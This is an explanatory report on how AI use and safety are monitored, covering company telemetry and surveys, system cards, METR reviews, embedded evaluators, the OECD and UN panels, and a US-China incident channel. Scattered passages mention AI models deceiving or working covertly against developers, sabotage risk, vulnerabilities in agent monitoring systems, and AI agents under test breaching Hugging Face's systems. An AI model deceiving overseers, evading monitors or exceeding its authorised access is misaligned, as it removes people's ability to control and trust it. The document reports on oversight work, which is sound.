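Microsoft estimates how many people use AI without looking at what they say to it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that the company starts with telemetry, the usage records its software sends back from customers' devices, and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and share of devices running other systems. It estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The rate was 27.5% in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but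 rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

Microsoft's estimate includes competitors' products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so it is broader than a study of one company's customers. However, it covers only selected websites and apps and leaves out AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Microsoft assigns a regional average to some countries without enough data, and its estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. Part of the measured gap between rich and poor countries therefore depends on Microsoft's adjustments.

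### Use that the figures miss

Each AI company has data only on its own customers, and often not on all of them. OpenAI's study covered consumers, so it provides little information about ChatGPT use in large organisations. Anthropic's data on API use cover only requests sent directly to the company, which excludes customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service.

AI use is also hard to track when a product runs on another company's model. If a software firm sells law offices a drafting tool that runs on Claude, Anthropic may receive the request without knowing which lawyer made it or whether the text ended up in a contract. The lawyer may not know that the tool uses Claude. Usage data could then show a legal drafting task without identifying the workplace, and a survey could find that a law office uses AI but miss which model it uses.

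When a business runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no log of the conversations. A survey may count the business as an AI user, but the Census Bureau's basic question does not cover which model it uses. If a serious flaw emerged in a popular open-weight model, neither the developer's usage data nor the survey would show which businesses needed a warning.

Simple adoption rates also do not measure how much authority an AI agent has. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters and one that lets an agent rearrange operations would both answer yes to the Census Bureau. The bureau's longer questionnaire covers 15 business functions, but a firm's answer that it uses AI in its IT department does not show whether an agent can shut down a server. Company logs may record that an agent issued a command without showing that the computer receiving it controlled a water pump.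 Officials worried about critical services would need to know what each agent can do and what happens if it fails.

Companies also decide which results to release. They have good reason to keep conversations private, but outsiders therefore cannot run a different classifier on the same sample to see whether the findings change. Percentages of a sample do not show total use, so coding's share could fall even as its total use grew, as can happen with a theme in the OECD's incident monitor. The companies could stop publishing at any time, and a change of classifier can make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones, as a new survey question can.

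### From use to effects on jobs

The simplest way to find out how AI has affected a firm's workers is to ask the firm, since data on whether it uses AI don't show this. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners using AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% said they had cut jobs because of it and 5% said they had added jobs.

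The Census Bureau's working paper found that AI had reduced employment at 2% of firms. This figure does not show what share of workers those firms employ or how many jobs each firm cut. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of jobs, so 2% of firms could in principle employ over half of all workers or almost none.

The executives in the four-country survey predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Both figures are only forecasts, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on surveys of managers alone.

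*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* compares how firms use AI with what they report about employment. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or spent more on changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts once the analysis accounted for these other factors. This is evidence that the kind of use matters, but it does not prove that AI caused the cuts. A firm trying to save money might adopt AI widely and also cut jobs for other reasons.

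AI companies have also tried to link AI use to jobs. Anthropic has analysed the tasks in its data by occupation and wage level (Anthropic 2026, January edition). Chatterji and colleagues matched some ChatGPT users to public information about their occupation and education, using a secure system that released results only for groups. These methods show which kinds of workers use AI and for what, but neither tracks whether individual users later lost their jobs, earned more or moved to other work.

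Outsiders cannot easily match people's AI use to their employment records, because the information is split between the companies and the government. The companies hold the conversations and remove identifying details before analysing them, which protects users but also removes what a researcher would need to find the same people in employment records. The Census Bureau makes firms' individual survey answers available at federal research data centres (Boettcher, 2024, *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*), but those answers do not identify which employees used AI. Legally required layoff notices record some job losses, but not the workers' past use of Claude or ChatGPT.

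Researchers can still compare whole occupations, but this leaves open the most important question, which is whether workers who use AI are more or less likely to lose their jobs. Suppose a country has 1,000 translators, 400 of them use AI, and 100 lose their jobs in a year. These totals don't show how many of the 100 used AI. If none of them did, the tools may have protected the people who adopted them. If all of them did, their employers may have learned from them that the work could be automated.

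## What AI companies disclose voluntarily about safety

Much of what outsiders know about the safety of frontier models comes from documents written by the developers. A few laws now require some of this reporting, but most of it began voluntarily, and the companies still decide most of the content. Developers can describe things that outside monitors cannot observe, such as tests on an unreleased model or how their staff use it, but readers usually cannot check these descriptions.

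### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. A typical card reports how well the model does at dangerous tasks such as hacking, how often it refuses harmful requests, and whether testers caught it deceiving them. A company with no legal duty to publish a card can do so late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first card for the model about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

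Cards from different companies are hard to compare because each company picks its own tests. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report scores on capability tests, such as programming, but seldom report results on tests of responsible behaviour.

Some cards include the work of outside testers. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, METR (2026) assessed whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would do so with the new model. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, one of them a limited version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds, though readers who see an outside tester's name in the card might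 assume that METR did.

Those thresholds come from a company's safety framework, its published plan for handling more dangerous models. The framework names capabilities that call for stronger protection, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, compares these plans. They commonly include protecting a model's weights from theft and stating when the company would stop a release.

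A company uses a framework to set out what it intends to do, and a risk report to argue that the risk from its current models is acceptable. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and these reviews show how well such arguments withstand scrutiny. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage for its review. Anthropic later sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the company to update the public version to match.

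Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 received a more critical review from METR (2026), which found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its model. METR considered the results weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

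METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR also concluded that the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Someone with only the public report would have had little chance of noticing this.

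### Threat reports and exchanges between companies

Companies that run their own models can see some of the misuse in their logs. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish threat reports on the criminals, spies and propagandists whose accounts they have closed. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The victims would have struggled to find out which AI system the criminal had used.

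Threat reports help readers learn about methods of attack but are a poor way to count attacks. They cover only the misuse that a company detected and chose to describe, so a company that improves its detection may appear to have a growing problem. They also miss most misuse of open-weight models, because the developer has no logs of their use.

Companies share more sensitive warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company finds a way round its safeguards that probably works on competitors' models too, it can warn them without telling attackers. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often companies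 send warnings or whether anyone acts on them.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The closest thing to a standard safety disclosure is the questionnaire of the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 group of wealthy democracies. In 2023, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

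The questions follow the code's 11 actions, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. Organisations describe how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, among other things. They are supposed to complete the questionnaire at least once a year, which could in time make it a form of monitoring.

Thirteen companies committed to taking part when the OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and seven Japanese companies. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, which include some of the companies building the most capable models, had not committed.

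Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 submissions for the OECD. The OECD's website now lists 25 reports for the first round, probably because some arrived after the analysis began. The number then stopped growing for a time, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, still counted 25 organisations on 4 May 2026 (*Hiroshima AI Process*). Later that month, the OECD reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the questionnaire, about twice as many as had published answers (OECD, 2026).

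The accuracy of the answers depends on the organisations, which must attest that the information is true to the best of their knowledge, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the reports but has stressed that listing an organisation is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. A company could truthfully describe a good incident-reporting procedure that its staff rarely follow. UDLAP, a Mexican university, recommended more structured guidance so that readers can compare answers, and more openness about auditing to show what companies do rather than what they intend.

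The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, after a pilot (OECD, 2026). It has a simpler interface and is meant to attract small and medium-sized firms, including those that deploy AI rather than develop it. The next analysis will use reports submitted by 1 September 2026. The changes should increase the number of responses, but more responses from small firms would not make up for the absence of a frontier developer. The revised questions may also make it harder to tell whether a company's practices have changed since 2025.

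### Studies that score the disclosures

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point for each fact a company discloses, such as the compute it used to train its main model. Stanford HAI reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025, companies disclosed least about training data, compute and the effects of models after release.

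These averages don't reliably show how much companies' openness changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the 21-point rise therefore happened because the researchers asked. For 2025 they added indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and they scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. xAI scored 14, so the newcomers lowered the average.

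The scores of companies that were assessed in both years are more informative, although the change of indicators affects them too. Meta fell from 60 to 31. It had published a detailed technical report for Llama 3 but no equivalent for Llama 4, so at least some of the decline in scores reflects less disclosure. The decline was not universal, as IBM rose from 64 to 95.

The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct more broadly. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies using evidence on 35 indicators. The evidence included public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to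 keep control of far more capable future systems. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and on indicators chosen by an advocacy group, so the underlying evidence is more useful than the grades.

Companies publish even less safety information about AI agents, which can act with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 agents using public information and correspondence with the developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Many agents run on another company's model, which may have its own system card. But that card does not cover every risk of the finished product, because the agent's developer decides which tools the agent can use and when it must ask for permission.

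In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to grade how well 16 companies had kept the eight commitments that the White House secured in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

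A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. A company may protect its model weights well but not disclose how, which is sensible if the details would help a thief. The study therefore cannot distinguish broken promises from those kept privately. An inspector with a right to see security records could tell them apart without publishing anything a thief could use.

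### Arguments for and against leaving it to companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two main reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable, and a full description of a model's safeguards would show people how to get around them. But outsiders may need the same details to judge a risk, as in METR's reviews.

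Supporters of voluntary reporting also point out that companies can change their practices quickly. A benchmark required by law could be useless within a few years, whereas a company reporting voluntarily can replace it in its next system card. Anthropic gave METR staff access to its internal systems about a month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit outside evaluators, and few governments could pass a law and appoint inspectors in that time.

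A company can drop a commitment it made voluntarily. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace.

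That argument may be right, but the change also shows how little a voluntary commitment binds a company when keeping it would hurt its business. Anthropic promised to do less under the new version, though it added regular risk reports and a roadmap for safety work. For an official who had relied on the old policy to predict when Anthropic would stop, the extra reports were a poor substitute.

The blogger Zvi thinks companies should honour their thresholds even when they believe a particular case should not count. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he argues that people rushing towards a release will find reasons to make exceptions, so they should agree on the rules beforehand. He accepts that companies sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but wants a much higher bar for changing one when a release is pending.

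### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same promise. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The table shows what they had arranged by late November.

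| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model tests, including attempts to defeat safeguards | Anthropic pays, and Accenture has other business with it |
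| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

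METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms were better than some evaluators had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

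Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot cut off their access by ending a contract. Anthropic's choice of Accenture also raises a question of independence. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research.

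OpenAI's scheme is more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read transcripts of earlier tests and the models' raw chains of thought, and can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

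Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen the arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that the industry has no standards for this work yet, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. But Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

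Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three staff members for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, the dispute gives employees who know of it a reason to be careful.

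By early December 2026 the new arrangements had produced little that the public could read. The main evidence for what deep access can achieve comes from work that began before the September promises. One example is METR's November report on Anthropic, which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish describes as separate from the embedded evaluations. METR used internal data to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and judged that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI. Outsiders with only rough estimates of Anthropic's compute could not have done this.

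METR also collected self-reports, which are weaker evidence. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR had warned in May against relying on similar survey answers, and the same caution applies here.

An earlier METR project shows that companies can share a lot without censoring most of the resulting report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted in the text. In another exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

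More access will not fix the tests' limitations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Evaluators inside a company can at least compare the results with how the model behaves in the company's daily work.

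OpenAI's evaluators have not yet reported. OpenAI announced its agreements with them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Transluce was due to start its six-week assessment in early December. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public version will omit the results on internal-only models and anything OpenAI has redacted.

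## Intergovernmental observatories and scientific panels

Governments also monitor AI together, through international organisations, expert panels and agreements between their testing institutes. An international body can ask dozens of countries the same question and expect most to answer, which a company or a non-profit usually can't. But hardly any of these bodies can require a company to hand over data, so they mostly compile what others have published or volunteered.

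### The OECD's AI Policy Observatory

The OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory in 2020 to help governments apply the AI principles that its members had adopted the year before. Besides the incident monitor, the observatory maintains a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions. National officials supply much of the content, such as a policy's aims and the body responsible for it. Someone drafting rules on AI in hiring can quickly find what other countries have done, but will seldom learn whether it worked. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counted over 40 types of AI policy instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and reported that evidence of their real-world effects is thin.

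The observatory gets its figures on investment and skills largely from private companies, including the data firm Preqin for venture capital and LinkedIn for skills. Using one supplier for many countries gives the figures a common format, but LinkedIn is more popular in some countries than in others. If few programmers in a country use the site, that country's AI workforce may look smaller than it is.

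In June 2025 the OECD published its AI capability indicators, which compare AI with people in nine areas, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and handling objects. Each area has five levels, and level 5 means AI can match the full range of human ability. Experts placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area, such as 3 for language and 2 for social interaction. An education ministry deciding what to teach would find these levels easier to use than METR's measure in hours or Epoch's in points. However, the ratings were about seven months old when they were published, and because there are only five levels, a model can improve a great deal without reaching the next one.

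The OECD has also worked on measuring each country's AI computing capacity. A method it published in 2025 uses cloud companies' own information about which of their locations offer AI chips. This can show that a country has such chips, but not how many or who is using them. An official who wanted those numbers would have to rely on estimates like Epoch's or ask the operators.

### AI Watch and what replaced it

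The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran AI Watch from December 2018. Its staff mapped the companies and universities active in AI, compared the national strategies of EU members, and collected examples of AI in public services. They also estimated how much Europe was investing in AI, for which the EU had set a target of €20 billion a year.

AI Watch has since ended, and no single service took over all its work. Another Commission project, Public Sector Tech Watch, kept collecting examples from public services. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys businesses about their use of AI, and the European AI Office oversees general-purpose models. In October 2025 the Commission announced a new observatory to track AI's effects on particular industries.

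Whittlestone and Clark expected monitoring to last longer inside government than in a think tank. But their argument was about functions that the law assigns to a public body, and AI Watch was based only on a European Commission plan. Anyone who used AI Watch's figures to follow a trend now has to combine them with figures from services that use different methods.

### The International AI Safety Report

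The governments at the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned a shared review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. Countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

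The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and on ways to manage those risks. It does not include new tests. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field changes quickly, two short updates appeared between them, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November.

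A review like this can cover only what has been researched. For example, the 2026 edition reports that criminals use AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail, but that systematic data on how often they do so are limited. The incident databases can't show how often it happens either, for the reasons already given, and police forces often don't record whether a fraud involved AI.

### The UN's scientific panel

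The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" but no power to demand data from companies or governments. The panel must produce one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

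The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China, which dominate the industry, have two members each. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. An American representative said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection as opaque, Inquirer reports. The objection about authority doesn't fit the resolution well, since the panel may not prescribe policy and so has little authority. The criticism of the selection has more force. The Secretary-General said he chose the members from more than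 2,600 candidates after an independent review, but two UN agencies and a UN office carried out that review.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report was due in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum for governments, companies and others, scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. Delegates had less than a week to read it. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the preliminary report's web page.

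Ten months is a long wait for the next report, judging by the panel's figures. The panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, task length would increase 2.7-fold to 5.7-fold over those ten months.

A brief can appear sooner. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces one, released on 21 September, on the July breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The panel released it about two months after the breach became public, and left the text unedited to have it ready for a gathering of world leaders. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the brief describes around 1,200 agents exchanging messages. METR had published the same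 number in August, after an investigation that required OpenAI's records. The panel added an interpretation and a comparison with other research, which is what its mandate allows.

Much of the preliminary report likewise comes from monitors described earlier. Its benchmark scores are from Epoch AI and its task lengths are from METR. The panel also reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35 and those elsewhere 13. These counts come from Stanford's AI Index, which got its data from Epoch. They total 107, but the Index counted 95 notable models released that year, perhaps because a model with developers in two countries counts twice.

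### The evidence dilemma

The Safety Report and the UN panel both warn of an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study it, so a government that waits for clear evidence of a harm may be too late to prevent it, while one that acts early may choose a rule that is useless or harmful.

The panel's findings include an example of each danger. It reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but that scientists do not know how large the risk is or when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. The clearest evidence would be an attack. On jobs, the panel cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If Denmark had passed emergency measures because of the American result, it might have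 been responding to a problem it did not have.

Two international bodies describe the same dilemma, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Bengio leads both and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Safety Report as its source for the idea. The reasoning is still sound, though the delay has two causes. Some evidence is late because the effects take time to appear, as with a child's education or a young programmer's career. Other evidence already exists but is in a company's files. A law requiring companies to report would shorten only the second kind of delay.

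According to the panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models. The panel compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which independent specialists assess to a common standard. It adds that AI companies have no agreed way to analyse how customers use their products while protecting privacy.

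The panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

| Subject | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks add up to growth for a whole economy |
| Jobs | The overall shape of the effects |
| Biological and chemical attacks | The size of the added risk from groups other than states |
| Environment | Total energy, water, emissions and waste, for lack of standard reporting |
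| Supply chain | The full effects, from mining to disposal of hardware |
| Policies | Which ones work in practice |
| People and societies | How the effects of daily use build up over years |

Company records would help most in measuring AI's environmental impact, since developers and data centre operators know how much electricity and water they use. These records would help less with questions about productivity or policy, which require comparing many firms and countries over time. Compulsory disclosure by AI companies would therefore fill only some of the listed gaps.

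The UN General Assembly limited the panel to civilian uses of AI, so the panel does not report on military AI, one of the subjects that most concern governments.

### Countries that cannot assess frontier models

The panel concludes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. This is an expert judgement, as the panel's summary gives no count of the countries that can. The panel also cites consistent UN findings that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

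Money is one obstacle, and a test designed in one country may also work poorly in another. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Scams also vary by region. A fraudster in East Africa might use AI to target mobile money accounts in a local language, and a safeguard built around American banking may not catch it. A government without its own testers would have to trust the developer or another country that the model is safe for its citizens.

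The panel suggests creating national and regional safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators. Regional institutes seem more realistic for small countries, because specialists are scarce and a good test of a model is useful to everyone who uses it. But a new institute would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and developers have less reason to give it to an institute that serves a small market.

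### The network of national institutes

The countries that already have such expertise work together through a network of AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, with the same ten members, it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier. The network's new name is also more accurate, since its members mostly compare testing methods.

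They have done so by running joint tests:

- In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in set-up could change its scores.
- In the second, members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Farsi.
- In the third, in mid-2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks.

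This work is slow, but it matters for anyone comparing results. If the British and Japanese institutes score the same model differently, a company can quote the result it prefers, and neither government knows whether the model or the method explains the difference. So far, the exercises have done more to improve methods than to produce warnings about particular models.

China is not a member, so the network leaves out the institutes of the only other country with several frontier developers. The UN panel describes a group of forums, including the network, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggests a permanent forum under the UN that any country could join.

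### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. It also announced a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The statement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not define which incidents would justify a message or what each side would have to reveal, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

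On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes nothing from him about the channel. Xi called in general terms for more communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). By late November, no one appears to have announced that the channel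 had opened. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

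The order of Triolo's two steps matters because governments can only share what they know over a hotline. Suppose an American company finds that one of its agents has broken into a Chinese hospital's network. If the company has no duty to tell the US government and keeps quiet, American officials have nothing to send. The Chinese side may then discover the intrusion itself and mistake it for a deliberate attack, which is the misunderstanding the hotline is meant to prevent.

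Progress may be slow even with such laws. An incident report may expose a weakness that the other country could exploit, and Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. However, the channel only requires each country to prefer a warning to a surprise, even if neither trusts the other's general intentions.

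### How these bodies compare with a single government

International bodies cover many countries but know little about what happens inside companies. The OECD can list the AI policies of 80 jurisdictions without knowing which models a developer is using in-house. The accuracy of these bodies' reports depends on the information they are given, though large groups of reviewers should catch some mistakes and overstatements. Bengio, for example, insists on separating what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

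Publications from these bodies range in timeliness from the OECD's daily incident monitor to yearly reports. The UN panel's September brief suggests that a scientific body can respond within weeks when others have already gathered the facts.

The independence of these bodies is harder to judge. UN panel members must disclose conflicts of interest and promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, but one member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Excluding everyone from industry would remove people who know how companies build frontier models, so disclosure is a reasonable compromise. Pressure also comes from governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that governments need to see such a panel as responsive to them, but that it must be free to tell them things they dislike if it is to be scientifically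 credible.

The OECD's work is the most likely to continue, since its member states fund it and it has collected statistics for decades. The UN panel is less secure because its secretariat depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. For the preliminary report, those contributions came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel at a review in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029.

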